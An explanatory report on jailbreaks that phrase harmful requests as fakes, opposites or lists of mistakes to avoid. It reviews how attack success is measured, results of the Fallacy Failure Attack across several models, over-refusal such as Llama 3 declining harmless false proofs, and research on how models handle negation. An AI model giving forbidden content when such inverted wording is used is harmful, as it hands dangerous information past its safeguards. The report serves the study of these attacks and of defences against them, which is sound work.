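# Jailbreaks that exploit negation, inversion and requests for what not to do

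## What these attacks are and how their success is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants that answer questions, and train them to refuse some requests, such as for instructions to build a bomb. Users and researchers have since looked for ways around these refusals. One family of methods involves asking for a fake version of the forbidden information, its opposite, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The answer sometimes contains the forbidden information anyway. Researchers have measured how often this happens and proposed several explanations.

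### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model learns from text that includes harmful material, so after its initial training it can produce such material. Safety training then teaches the model which requests to refuse or to answer only in part.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage training method. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate examples. To make them, OpenAI gives a model a risky request with the written policy for that kind of request, records its reasoning and answer, and discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. For OpenAI's earlier models, the only good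 answers were refusals of harmful requests and full help with harmless ones.

For GPT-5, the company changed the scoring to give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and used their product, *h* × *s*, as the reward. An answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and so gets no reward, however useful it is. Suppose a curt refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a safe general overview scores 1 and 0.6. The overview gets three times the reward, so training pushes the model towards partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes a wider shift in the same direction. Counting refusals is therefore a less informative measure of a model's safety than it once was.

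A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives content its safety training should have made it refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples including requests in Morse code or Swahili and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. An attacker can usually use the same method for requests on different topics, such as fraud or weapons.

Jailbreaks often fail. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first directly and then under eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The 11.08% figure is probably higher than it would be for harmful requests in general, because the team kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models in a trial run. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe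 answers under attack. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the test, keeps its list of attacks secret, so the eleven may or may not include inverted requests.

### Three forms of inverted request

An inverted request states as its aim the negation, the opposite or a false version of what the asker wants.

A fake-version request asks for a false but believable answer. For example, someone who wants to know the capital of Australia might ask for a wrong answer that would fool a tourist. Sydney would fit the request, but if the model gives Canberra as the false answer, it has revealed the correct one. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, turned this idea into a jailbreak and tested it on five models.

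An opposite-task request asks for the protective counterpart of a harmful task, and often for a contrast with the harmful task itself. In a baking analogy, someone who wants a cake to sink asks how to keep a cake from sinking and requests a comparison with one that sinks. The first part of the answer is good advice, but the comparison contains the information the person wanted. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) introduced this form.

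A what-not-to-do request asks for mistakes to avoid, bad examples or counterexamples. A list of ways to ruin a loaf of bread, for example, contains the same information whether the reader wants to avoid them or follow them. Telangana Today's *ChatGPT tricked by a Twitter user; here’s what happened* (April 2023) described an early example, a screenshot in which ChatGPT refused to name websites with pirated films and music, then named them, with links, when the user asked which sites to avoid.

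*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) used preset attacks to test 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers adapt and publish in OpenAI's store. One of the seven weaknesses tested was to "reverse psychology", which in everyday speech means arguing for the opposite of what one wants. Of the custom GPTs, 31.36% failed all seven tests, so at least that share gave way to reverse psychology. OpenAI's own unmodified models were more secure on the whole, but they were also vulnerable to reverse psychology. These results are only a rough guide to what-not-to-do requests, because the label can cover other attacks too. *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), for example, uses "reverse psychology" for a variant in which the asker states something false and waits for the correction. If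 the asker says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model will probably reply that the capital is Canberra.

Whether a request is inverted depends on its meaning, and the word "not" is a poor guide to that. "Why is my bread not rising?" contains "not" but is a plain question from someone who wants bread to rise. "How do I keep a cake from sinking?" is the opposite of a request to sink a cake, even though it doesn't contain "not".

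Attacks that write text backwards fall outside the subject of this report, although their names can make them sound like inversion. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the words or letters in a harmful request, so that "bread" would become "daerb", and relies on the model to turn the text back. The reversal hides the request from filters, much as a cipher would, but doesn't change its meaning.

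Most inverted requests are harmless. Safety advice consists largely of things not to do, such as pouring water on burning fat. Teachers collect typical errors and give pupils flawed proofs to correct. Programmers spend much of their time on code that fails. A parent who wanted to block piracy sites at home could have sent ChatGPT the question in the 2023 screenshot. Refusing every such request would be over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 refused even to write a false proof of a mathematical theorem.

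### How an experiment works

*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a fixed list of harmful requests that a model should refuse, called a benchmark. They reword each request using the attack being tested and send it to the target model. A judge, which may be a person or another language model, then decides whether the answer counts as harmful. Many teams also send the original requests as a control. When Sachdeva and colleagues did so, no model gave harmful answers to more than 4% of the requests in any of their three benchmarks.

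AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, is the most common benchmark in work on inverted requests. A language model wrote the instructions, and some are repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 about making a bomb. Many researchers therefore use a subset of 50 distinct requests. Each request in the subset accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, so a difference of a few points between two attacks means little.

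The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge rules that the attack obtained harmful content. If the judge finds harmful content in the answers to 37 of 50 requests, the rate is 74%.

Judges differ in strictness. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm) and counted only answers rated 5 as successes. Sachdeva and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 and a human reader, one of the authors, both judged it harmful. Any judge can also make mistakes.

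The other is the number of attempts. Zhou and colleagues tried each request with three different background stories and kept the most harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out what retries do to a success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

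1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of working at least once in three attempts. One that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance in ninety attempts. Real attempts at the same request are seldom independent, so the formula is more reliable for showing that repeated attempts raise the success rate than for estimating by how much.

### Why "did not refuse" and "gave harmful content" differ

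Early studies often used no judge and instead counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). This check needs few resources and measures the bypass rate, the share of harmful requests that the target model does not refuse.

The bypass rate and the attack success rate can differ. For example, suppose a bakery trains an assistant never to give out its bread recipe, and six customers try to get it with inverted requests.

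| | The assistant's answer | Refusal phrase in the answer? | Real recipe in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines | Yes | No |
| 2 | Repeats the question in other words | No | No |
| 3 | Talks about the history of bread | No | No |
| 4 | Makes up a recipe that would not rise | No | No |
| 5 | Warns against copying the recipe, then gives it | No | Yes |
| 6 | Apologises and declines, then gives the recipe anyway | Yes | Yes |

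A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none in answers 2 to 5, so the bypass rate is four out of six, or 67%. A judge who looks for the recipe finds it in answers 5 and 6, so the attack success rate is 33%.

Answer 4 matters most for inverted requests. When a user asks for a fake recipe and the assistant writes one, it follows the request without revealing anything harmful, yet the bypass rate counts the answer as a success for the attacker. Something similar happens when a model answers an opposite-task request with only the protective advice. Answers that also include the harmful advice can be hard to judge. Sachdeva and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled to assign harm scores to answers that combined safe and unsafe material.

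Maple and colleagues score each answer twice because an answer can condemn a harmful act and still help someone carry it out, as answer 5 does. One score measures whether the answer treats the act as acceptable, and the other measures whether it helps someone carry it out. Something like answer 6 must also occur, even though it looks far-fetched. Zhou and colleagues list figures from earlier papers, including a bypass rate of 30% and an attack success rate of 54% for an older attack on GPT-3.5. Those rates are possible only if some answers that contained a refusal phrase also earned the top harm rating.

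Measured success sometimes depends heavily on how answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, 96.0% of requests succeeded by the refusal-phrase check, but only 2.7% did by a stricter judge. When the team read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Mu used a collection of 330 answers to jailbreaks, none of which were refusals. Human readers had accepted only 73 of them as successful.

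The gap is much smaller for the fake-version request, but it remains. GPT-4 failed to refuse 96.3% of the requests that Zhou and colleagues sent, and 73.8% of all its answers got the top harm rating. So the judge rated most of the answers that weren't refusals as seriously harmful, and this result needs explaining. The gap is also a reason to check what any published "success rate" measures. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition. Depending on the study, success can mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt at an answer, or that the answer fulfilled the harmful aim.

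There are three proposed explanations for why inverted requests obtain harmful content. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model asked for a false answer often cannot make one up and gives the true one. The second explanation is that safety training taught models how harmful requests are usually worded, and inverted requests are worded differently. The third, which builds on work by Sachdeva and colleagues, is that a request and its opposite draw on the same knowledge, so a model explaining how to prevent a harm is already using most of what it would need to explain how to cause it.

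## First explanation: models asked for a false answer tend to give the true one

Zhou and colleagues argue that telling the truth is easier than lying well. A person can answer "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" honestly just by doing the sum, but to give a believable wrong answer, they also have to avoid the right one and make the wrong one look right. Earlier studies had found that language models were bad at judging whether their own answers were correct, so the team suspected that models would also be bad at lying deliberately. If so, a model that agrees to write a fake answer will often write the real one.

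### The pilot experiment

Zhou and colleagues first tried this on harmless questions. They drew 100 at random from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (competition maths), HotPotQA (general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts) and ProofWriter (deductions from a given list of facts and rules). They put each question to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, twice: in an "honest" mode that requested a correct step-by-step solution, and in a "fallacious" mode that requested a wrong one with an explanation of the mistake. They marked the final answers from both modes against the answer key.

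A model that was good at giving false answers on request would score well in the honest mode and close to zero in the fallacious mode. GPT-3.5 scored about equally well in both modes on all four benchmarks.

The team's main example is the sum of 1/2 and 1/3. Asked for a fallacious solution, the model:

1. wrote down 1/2 + 1/3;
2. converted the fractions to a common denominator, 3/6 + 2/6;
3. added them to get 5/6;
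4. concluded that 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

Every step is correct, but the model still had to explain a mistake, so it picked step 3 and wrote that "the correct sum should be 5/6, not 5/6". Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had produced the form of an explanation without any judgement behind it. The model did the same with a HotPotQA question about the nationality of the author of *Fifty Shades Freed*. It correctly answered that E. L. James is English, then objected that an author might not share the nationality of her pen name.

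This striking result comes from only one model and one way of asking. The request put the solution before the explanation, and a language model writes from beginning to end, so GPT-3.5 had to write each step before it had written anything about where the error would go. Scoring only the final answers also slightly favors the paper's conclusion, because a solution with a wrong step in the middle and the right number at the end would count as a failure to lie.

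### From arithmetic to an attack

The team used this weakness to build a jailbreak called the Fallacy Failure Attack. It assumes that a model will treat a request for a fake harmful procedure as harmless, since a fake procedure should be useless, but will give the true procedure anyway. If the first assumption is wrong, the model refuses, and if the second is wrong, the asker gets a procedure that doesn't work.

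Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on 160 harmful requests, 50 from AdvBench and 110 from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 categories of prohibited use. The full attack asked for a false but believable answer and added a background story with an innocent purpose. For each model, the table compares the results with those of the best of four earlier attacks.

| Model | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Best earlier attack's success rate |
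|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 88.1% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 96.3% | 73.8% | 32% |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.5% | 73.1% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3% | 24.4% | 28.7% |

Direct requests succeeded 6% of the time on Gemini-Pro and never on the other four models. The attack worked on most of these models, and on GPT-4 it more than doubled the best earlier result.

To show that the second premise explains their attack's success, Zhou and colleagues compared the Fallacy Failure Attack with DeepInception, an older attack that wraps the harmful request in layers of fiction. GPT-4 refused none of the DeepInception requests, but none of its answers got the top harm rating. The team suggests that a model asked for science fiction writes about imaginary technology, whereas a model asked for a believable fake gives the real facts. The results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model,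 fit this explanation. It also refused none of the DeepInception requests, but the attack succeeded only 32.5% of the time. On Gemini-Pro, however, DeepInception succeeded on 78% of requests, slightly more than the Fallacy Failure Attack, so fiction does not always make an answer harmless.

### How much the request for falsehood does by itself

The team also tested the attack with parts removed, using two models and a random quarter of the requests (40). With only the request for a false version left, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 30% on Gemini-Pro, compared with 77.5% and 60% for the full attack on the same requests. In a separate comparison, adding a background story to a direct harmful request mostly made little difference, although one science-fiction story worked well on GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. The request for falsehood therefore seems to account for much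 of the attack's success, and the other parts add to it.

The 55% needs some caution. The same row of results gives an average harm score of 2.52 on the scale from 1 to 5. If 55% of the answers scored 5 and all the others scored the minimum of 1, the average would be

0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2,

so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The corresponding row for Gemini-Pro also has an average of 2.52, where it is possible. A copying error in the GPT-3.5 average seems the likeliest explanation, and in that case the 55% would stand.

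When the team added only the demand for believability to the bare request, success on Gemini-Pro rose from 30% to 65%, higher than for the full attack. On GPT-3.5 it fell from 55% to 52.5%, a difference of one request. Zhou and colleagues report that without the demand a model might write something naively fictional, which nobody would take for a real procedure. This fits poorly with their theory, because an obviously silly procedure is still a false one. A model that could not help telling the truth would tell it whether or not the asker wanted a convincing fake.

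### The Llama 3 exception

Llama-3-8B refused more than half of the requests. The team read its answers and found that it tended to reject any instruction to create false or deceptive content, even when the content was harmless. The clearest case is its refusal to write a false mathematical proof.

The first premise, that the word "fake" makes a request look innocent, was wrong for Llama 3, which refused requests because they contained the word. This protected it from most of the attack but also made it refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues don't recommend this trade-off, because they regard the ability to write a fallacy as a useful part of intelligence. The protection also depended partly on vocabulary, since Llama 3 refused fewer requests when another model reworded them in a test of defences.

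The exception is much weaker evidence about the second premise, which concerns what a model writes once it has agreed to help. About half of the answers that Llama 3 did give received the top harm rating, compared with roughly 77% to 90% for the other four models. Llama 3 may have been better at writing false answers, but it may equally have given vaguer answers, and a harm score can't distinguish between the two.

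### Failing to lie and lying well

A fake answer can also contain the truth because it has to be convincing. Suppose someone asks for a false bread recipe that would fool an experienced baker. A good fake has the right flour, the right amount of water and the right oven temperature, but one error, such as mixing the yeast into boiling water, which kills it. If the recipe has twenty steps, the other nineteen are correct. A reader who knows something about baking may well spot the bad step and correct it.

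In this case the model has competently done what the user asked, rather than leaking anything by accident, because a believable falsehood has to stay close to the truth. The fraction sum is different, since GPT-3.5 altered none of the steps. Zhou and colleagues' explanation covers the fraction sum, but their attack results could come from either cause or both.

The two causes lead to different predictions. Because the capital of Australia is a single fact, a believable lie about it ("Sydney") need not contain any of the truth. A model that cannot lie would still answer "Canberra", while one that lies well would answer "Sydney". If the attack works because models are bad at lying, it should weaken as they get better at it, but if it works because good lies are mostly true, better liars will still reveal nine correct steps out of ten.

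Research on human liars shows that lies built around a real event can be mostly true. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of something that had happened to them and a deceptive version of the same event, then mark the lies in the deceptive version. A typical deceptive account was about two-thirds true, and a language model that the researchers trained to tell the two apart was right only 64% of the time. This is partly because the researchers told participants not to invent a new event. But participants also had good reason to be convincing, since a credible story gave them a chance of winning £50.

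We can't determine from the attack's success rates which cause was at work. The judge rated only harm, and nobody checked the answers' facts systematically. Zhou and colleagues' evidence that the answers were factual consists of sample outputs. A dangerous procedure with one wrong step reads much like a correct one, so both would probably get the same rating. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4's 73.8% success rate how many of its answers would have worked, or how many contained a deliberate error. An expert would have to check the answers step by step to find out.

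### Short wrong answers on request

All five models in the attack experiment are old, and researchers have since asked many newer ones for wrong answers, usually for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) needed many false but harmless answers to study what happens to a model trained on them. They had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite the answers three times to make them worse.

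The models could give false answers on request and vary how wrong they were. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave Madrid as a mildly wrong answer, London as a worse one and a spot floating in the Gulf of Mexico as the most wrong, without using the word "Paris" in any of them.

The team did not trust the models to answer wrongly every time, so it had another model, GPT-4o, sort the trivia answers into refusals, wrong answers that hinted at the truth, correct answers and confident wrong answers. The team kept only the last group. Hints and correct answers are both leaks of the kind that Zhou and colleagues describe. The sorting scheme shows that the team was guarding against these leaks, but not how often they happened.

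The mathematics answers show that a wrong solution can still contain mostly correct working. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues told the models to make exactly one step wrong and to carry the error forward. Their scale of wrongness has a level for solutions with only one wrong step. One problem requires finding 90% of half of 240, which is 108. In the mildest wrong version, Qwen2.5-7B correctly halved 240 to get 120 and set up the multiplication by 0.90, but then gave the result as 110. Anyone who wanted the true answer could get it by redoing the last step.

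Models from GPT-3.5's generation could tell short lies too. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) instructed several models to lie, including text-davinci-003, an earlier member of the GPT-3.5 series. They asked each model only questions it normally answered correctly, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be an honest mistake. The GPT-3.5 model lied often but not reliably. Its lies were nearly always plausible. For example, when asked who developed Windows 95, it would name another company. It lied much more often when the researchers had it think before answering. In one example, it noted that the capital of Spain is Madrid and that it was supposed to lie, then answered "Berlin".

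That finding may explain some of GPT-3.5's failures to lie in the pilot, because the fallacious mode gave the model no space to note the right answer and plan a false one.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, points the same way. It gave models lists of easy questions and told them to answer a certain number correctly and the rest incorrectly. On the English version, OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded 93.9% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus 90.3%. Both reasoned through the problem before replying. GPT-4.1, which replies directly, scored 30.8%. The open model Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% in the version that reasons first and 21.9% in the version that doesn't. Reasoning did not guarantee a high score, since GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 32.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero.

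These scores understate how well models can give false answers, because a model also fails if it gives four wrong answers when told to give five. But some of the failures were what Zhou and colleagues would expect. When told to get only one of five questions right, the Chinese model Doubao 1.6 answered all five correctly, including the first, which asked what the Earth revolves around.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried an even simpler task, in which a model only had to call true statements false and false ones true. They report that under this instruction the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%, while that of Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, fell only from 96% to 92%. The natural reading is that Llama reversed nearly all its answers and Mistral almost none. The caption to these results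 is ambiguous, though, and the figures could be read the other way round, with Mistral as the model that followed the instruction. On either reading, one small model followed the instruction almost every time and the other hardly ever did.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and read off which words its inner layers favoured at each point. Two candidate lies, "Sydney" and "Melbourne", appeared while the model was still processing the formatting markers that come just before its reply. They then switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. On questions where the model had lied more than 90% of the time, disabling 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to the level of its ordinary errors. With 20 disabled, the model responded to an instruction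 to lie about Jeff Bezos by accurately describing him as the founder of Amazon.

Huan and colleagues' results therefore support half of Zhou and colleagues' argument. Lying did take extra processing in this model, and when that processing failed, the model gave the true answer. But the model was able to lie, and Huan and colleagues also found that this ability improves with a model's size and with reasoning. On the likelier reading of Long and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 refused all false content, and Huan and colleagues' results suggest that the next version did not. However, neither team used the same kind of request as Zhou and colleagues.

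### Longer wrong answers

The original finding has held up better for multi-step reasoning. Most of the recent evidence comes from education, where developers want models to play pupils who make mistakes so that trainee teachers or tutoring programs can practise on them.

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a maths problem and a pupil's flawed working, with the final answer hidden, and told them to continue the pupil's reasoning without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the 11 models tested, was the worst at this. It reached the pupil's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. Five worked examples barely helped. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer 34.4% of the time, and a much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, did so about 20% of the time.

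The same team describes a failure that closely resembles the fraction sum. In the problem, a woman buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left, so the package held 10. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4 for reasoning that would lead a pupil to answer 4. The model set up the right equation and solved it correctly to get 10, then subtracted 6 in the last line for no good reason. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge" and had to filter such answers out.

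These tasks are harder than inventing just any wrong answer, because the model has to follow a particular mistake or reach a particular wrong number. That difficulty could explain why a model fails to give the requested answer, but not why Claude Opus 4.6 so often gave the correct answer rather than a different wrong one.

Models playing a character in conversation also reveal knowledge that the character should not have. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied models playing primary-school children with fixed misconceptions. They replayed moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. In a subtraction exercise, it slipped again in 61.7% of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. The researchers chose these moments because the model had already failed at them, so the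 rates are poor evidence of how common such slips are. More capable models generally slipped less, the reverse of what Ikram and colleagues found. Extra reasoning did not consistently help, and in the longer conversations GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often with it than without.

It is unclear whether models fail at these tasks because they can't do them or because training has given them a strong habit of answering correctly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures in part to this habit, since developers train models to be broadly capable and to correct themselves. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the people who write training examples almost always write correct answers, so a model rarely practises giving wrong ones. When they let models try each task in *Inverse IFEval* 32 times and kept the best attempt, four of five models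 scored around 90% or higher across the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks such as writing with deliberate typos. That looks more like habit than inability, and developers could train models out of it.

If developers did so, models would stop making the mistake in the fraction sum. The problem with the bread recipe would remain, because a user who asks for a convincing fake is asking for something mostly true.

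## How language models process the word "not"

Missing the negation in a request might also lead a model to give the truth when someone asks for something else. Language models have long made such mistakes. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes studies from 2020 in which early models were more likely to complete "A robin is not a" with a wrong word, such as "bird", than with a right one. At first, larger models did no better. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) compared ordinary prompts with negated versions and found that larger models did worse on the negated ones, while average accuracy over both versions stayed near 50%. A model that ignores "not" would produce this pattern on any task with two options. If it gets 80% of the plain versions right and gives the same answers to the negated versions, it gets 20% of those right, for an average of 50%.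 A better model that gets 90% of the plain versions right gets only 10% of the negated ones right. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) reports that negated questions were also among the first four tasks that the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition, identified as harder for larger models.

### How often current models repeat the original answer

Current models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of India?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of India?", to which any other city is a correct answer. The questions came from six existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning about invented worlds, and pictures. A program found the part of each question that asks for the answer and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing 126,756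 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole of the original. It rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" added a sense of time, leaving 105,048.

The team gave both versions of each question to eight models and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the plain version. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer under negation in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Across all eight models, the share of changed answers ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1-8B to 63% for Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google. The new answers were nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city. Larger models no longer did worse, at least within the Gemma family, where the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters changed their answers 39%, 47% and 63% of the time.

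These questions are odd, which makes the results harder to interpret. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of India, and a person who types that question may have made a mistake. A model that answers "New Delhi" could be ignoring the "not" as a probable error. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* similarly conjectured in 2022 that large models treat a rare negation as a grammatical mistake. Yoon and colleagues told their judge to disregard whether a question sounded natural, so the benchmark doesn't rule this out. Someone who requests a fake answer states outright that they want something false, which leaves less room for this reading. The team did build a variant, labelled "incorrect option", that used an instruction instead of a negating word. It sounds closer to a request for a fake answer, but they left it out of the benchmark.

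Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this link varied by model. One might have expected the opposite, since a model that is confident about which city is the capital should also be confident about which answer to avoid.

Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country would do well on Spain and badly on France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions where the favoured answer was also the original answer with questions where it wasn't. Models changed their answer less often when the two matched in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

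### What happens inside the model

To find out how a model arrives at its answer, Yoon and colleagues ran the plain and negated versions of a question, copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They did most of this work on Gemma 3-12B. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", their account goes as follows:

1. Early layers pass the negation to the words that set the type of answer, "the capital of".
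2. Middle layers carry it to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer. The negation shifts the model's internal state there in much the same direction for every question.
3. Attention heads that would normally retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain", so "Madrid" loses support.
4. Other heads strengthen the category, so that the model still expects to name a city.
5. A small set of neurons, the simple units that make up much of the network, promotes favoured members of that category, such as "Paris".

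When the team subtracted the shift in step 2, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where it had changed its answer.

This process has no reliable check that the favoured answer differs from the original one. Research suggests that people first call up what a negated sentence denies, then use it to work out what to exclude. Gemma instead weakens the original answer and promotes a stock alternative. This can fail because the original answer keeps too much support, or because the stock alternative is the answer it should avoid. One important head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures, so the head still responded to the negation in failures, but less strongly.

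This account is incomplete. When the team artificially strengthened the mechanism on 606 questions where Gemma had repeated its answer, the model still repeated it 57.6% of the time. The evidence for a single shared shift comes mainly from the two Gemma models. At the layers used for comparison, subtracting the shift restored the original answer much less often in Qwen3.5-9B and had almost no effect in Llama 3.1-8B. The team also did not show why confidence is associated with repetition. They tested whether the heads in step 3 gave the original answer more support in the cases that later failed, and found no sign of this in any of the four models.

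Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma to respond more strongly to negation. Let *s* be the model's score for a possible answer to the plain question and *s*′ its score for the same answer to the negated question. The training target is

*s* + *β*(*s*′ − *s*),

where *β* is at least 1 and larger values exaggerate the change that the negation already causes. The method picks the smallest *β* at which some other answer leads the original by as much as the original used to lead. For example, suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. "Madrid" still wins under negation. Its original lead was 4 points, and *β* = 8/3 gives "Paris" a lead of 4, with scores of about 8.7 and 4.7.

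After training on one of the general-knowledge benchmarks, Gemma changed its answer on new questions from that benchmark 96.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. On the other five benchmarks the figure rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. Developers could therefore probably remove much of this weakness.

### Shortcuts that override the negation

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, offer a different account of why models fail. They are not the team that designed the Fallacy Failure Attack. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, mostly unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the model's scores for a right next word ("dog") and a wrong one ("frog"). They tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each, none of them trained as assistants.

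| Model | Correct on plain prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Scores moved the right way | Correct on negated prompts with later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
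| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models performed at about chance on negated prompts, but in more than 95% of pairs the negation moved the scores in the right direction. For example, "frog" might lead "dog" by six points in the plain prompt and by one point in the negated one. The negation has narrowed the gap, but "frog" still ranks first. The pattern was similar when the team averaged over several right and wrong words for each prompt, with accuracy on negated prompts between 53% and 64%.

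Zhejian Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated prompts to attention heads in the middle and later layers that act as shortcuts. These heads promote "frog" after "amphibian", even with a "not" in between, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the team made every head from a chosen layer onwards attend only to the first and the current word or symbol. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by between 8 and 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team reports the best layer for each model. About a third of the answers were still wrong, but the improvement shows that the later heads were suppressing some correct answers.

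The shortcuts seem to form early in training. Across published snapshots of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, the model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off.

Zhejian Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model answers a negated prompt correctly. It could use suppression, promoting animals in general and then demoting amphibians, or construction, forming an internal representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes words such as "mammal". To compare the two, the researchers translated the output of Llama's middle attention layers into the words it promoted or demoted most. The output promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model then labelled the words. It identified promoted words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and demoted words related to the original concept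 in just over 30%. The researchers conclude that models do both but rely more on construction. The labelling was lenient, since an example counted if one related word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The teams disagree about what goes wrong. Zhejian Zhou and colleagues argue that the model processes the negation correctly, but a separate shortcut then overrides it. Yoon and colleagues argue that the processing itself is faulty, because it can be too weak or can promote the answer it should exclude. They also disagree about how a model answers correctly. If a model constructs a meaning for "not an amphibian", the alternative it promotes depends on what the prompt excludes. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the model promotes much the same answers whichever one it has to avoid.

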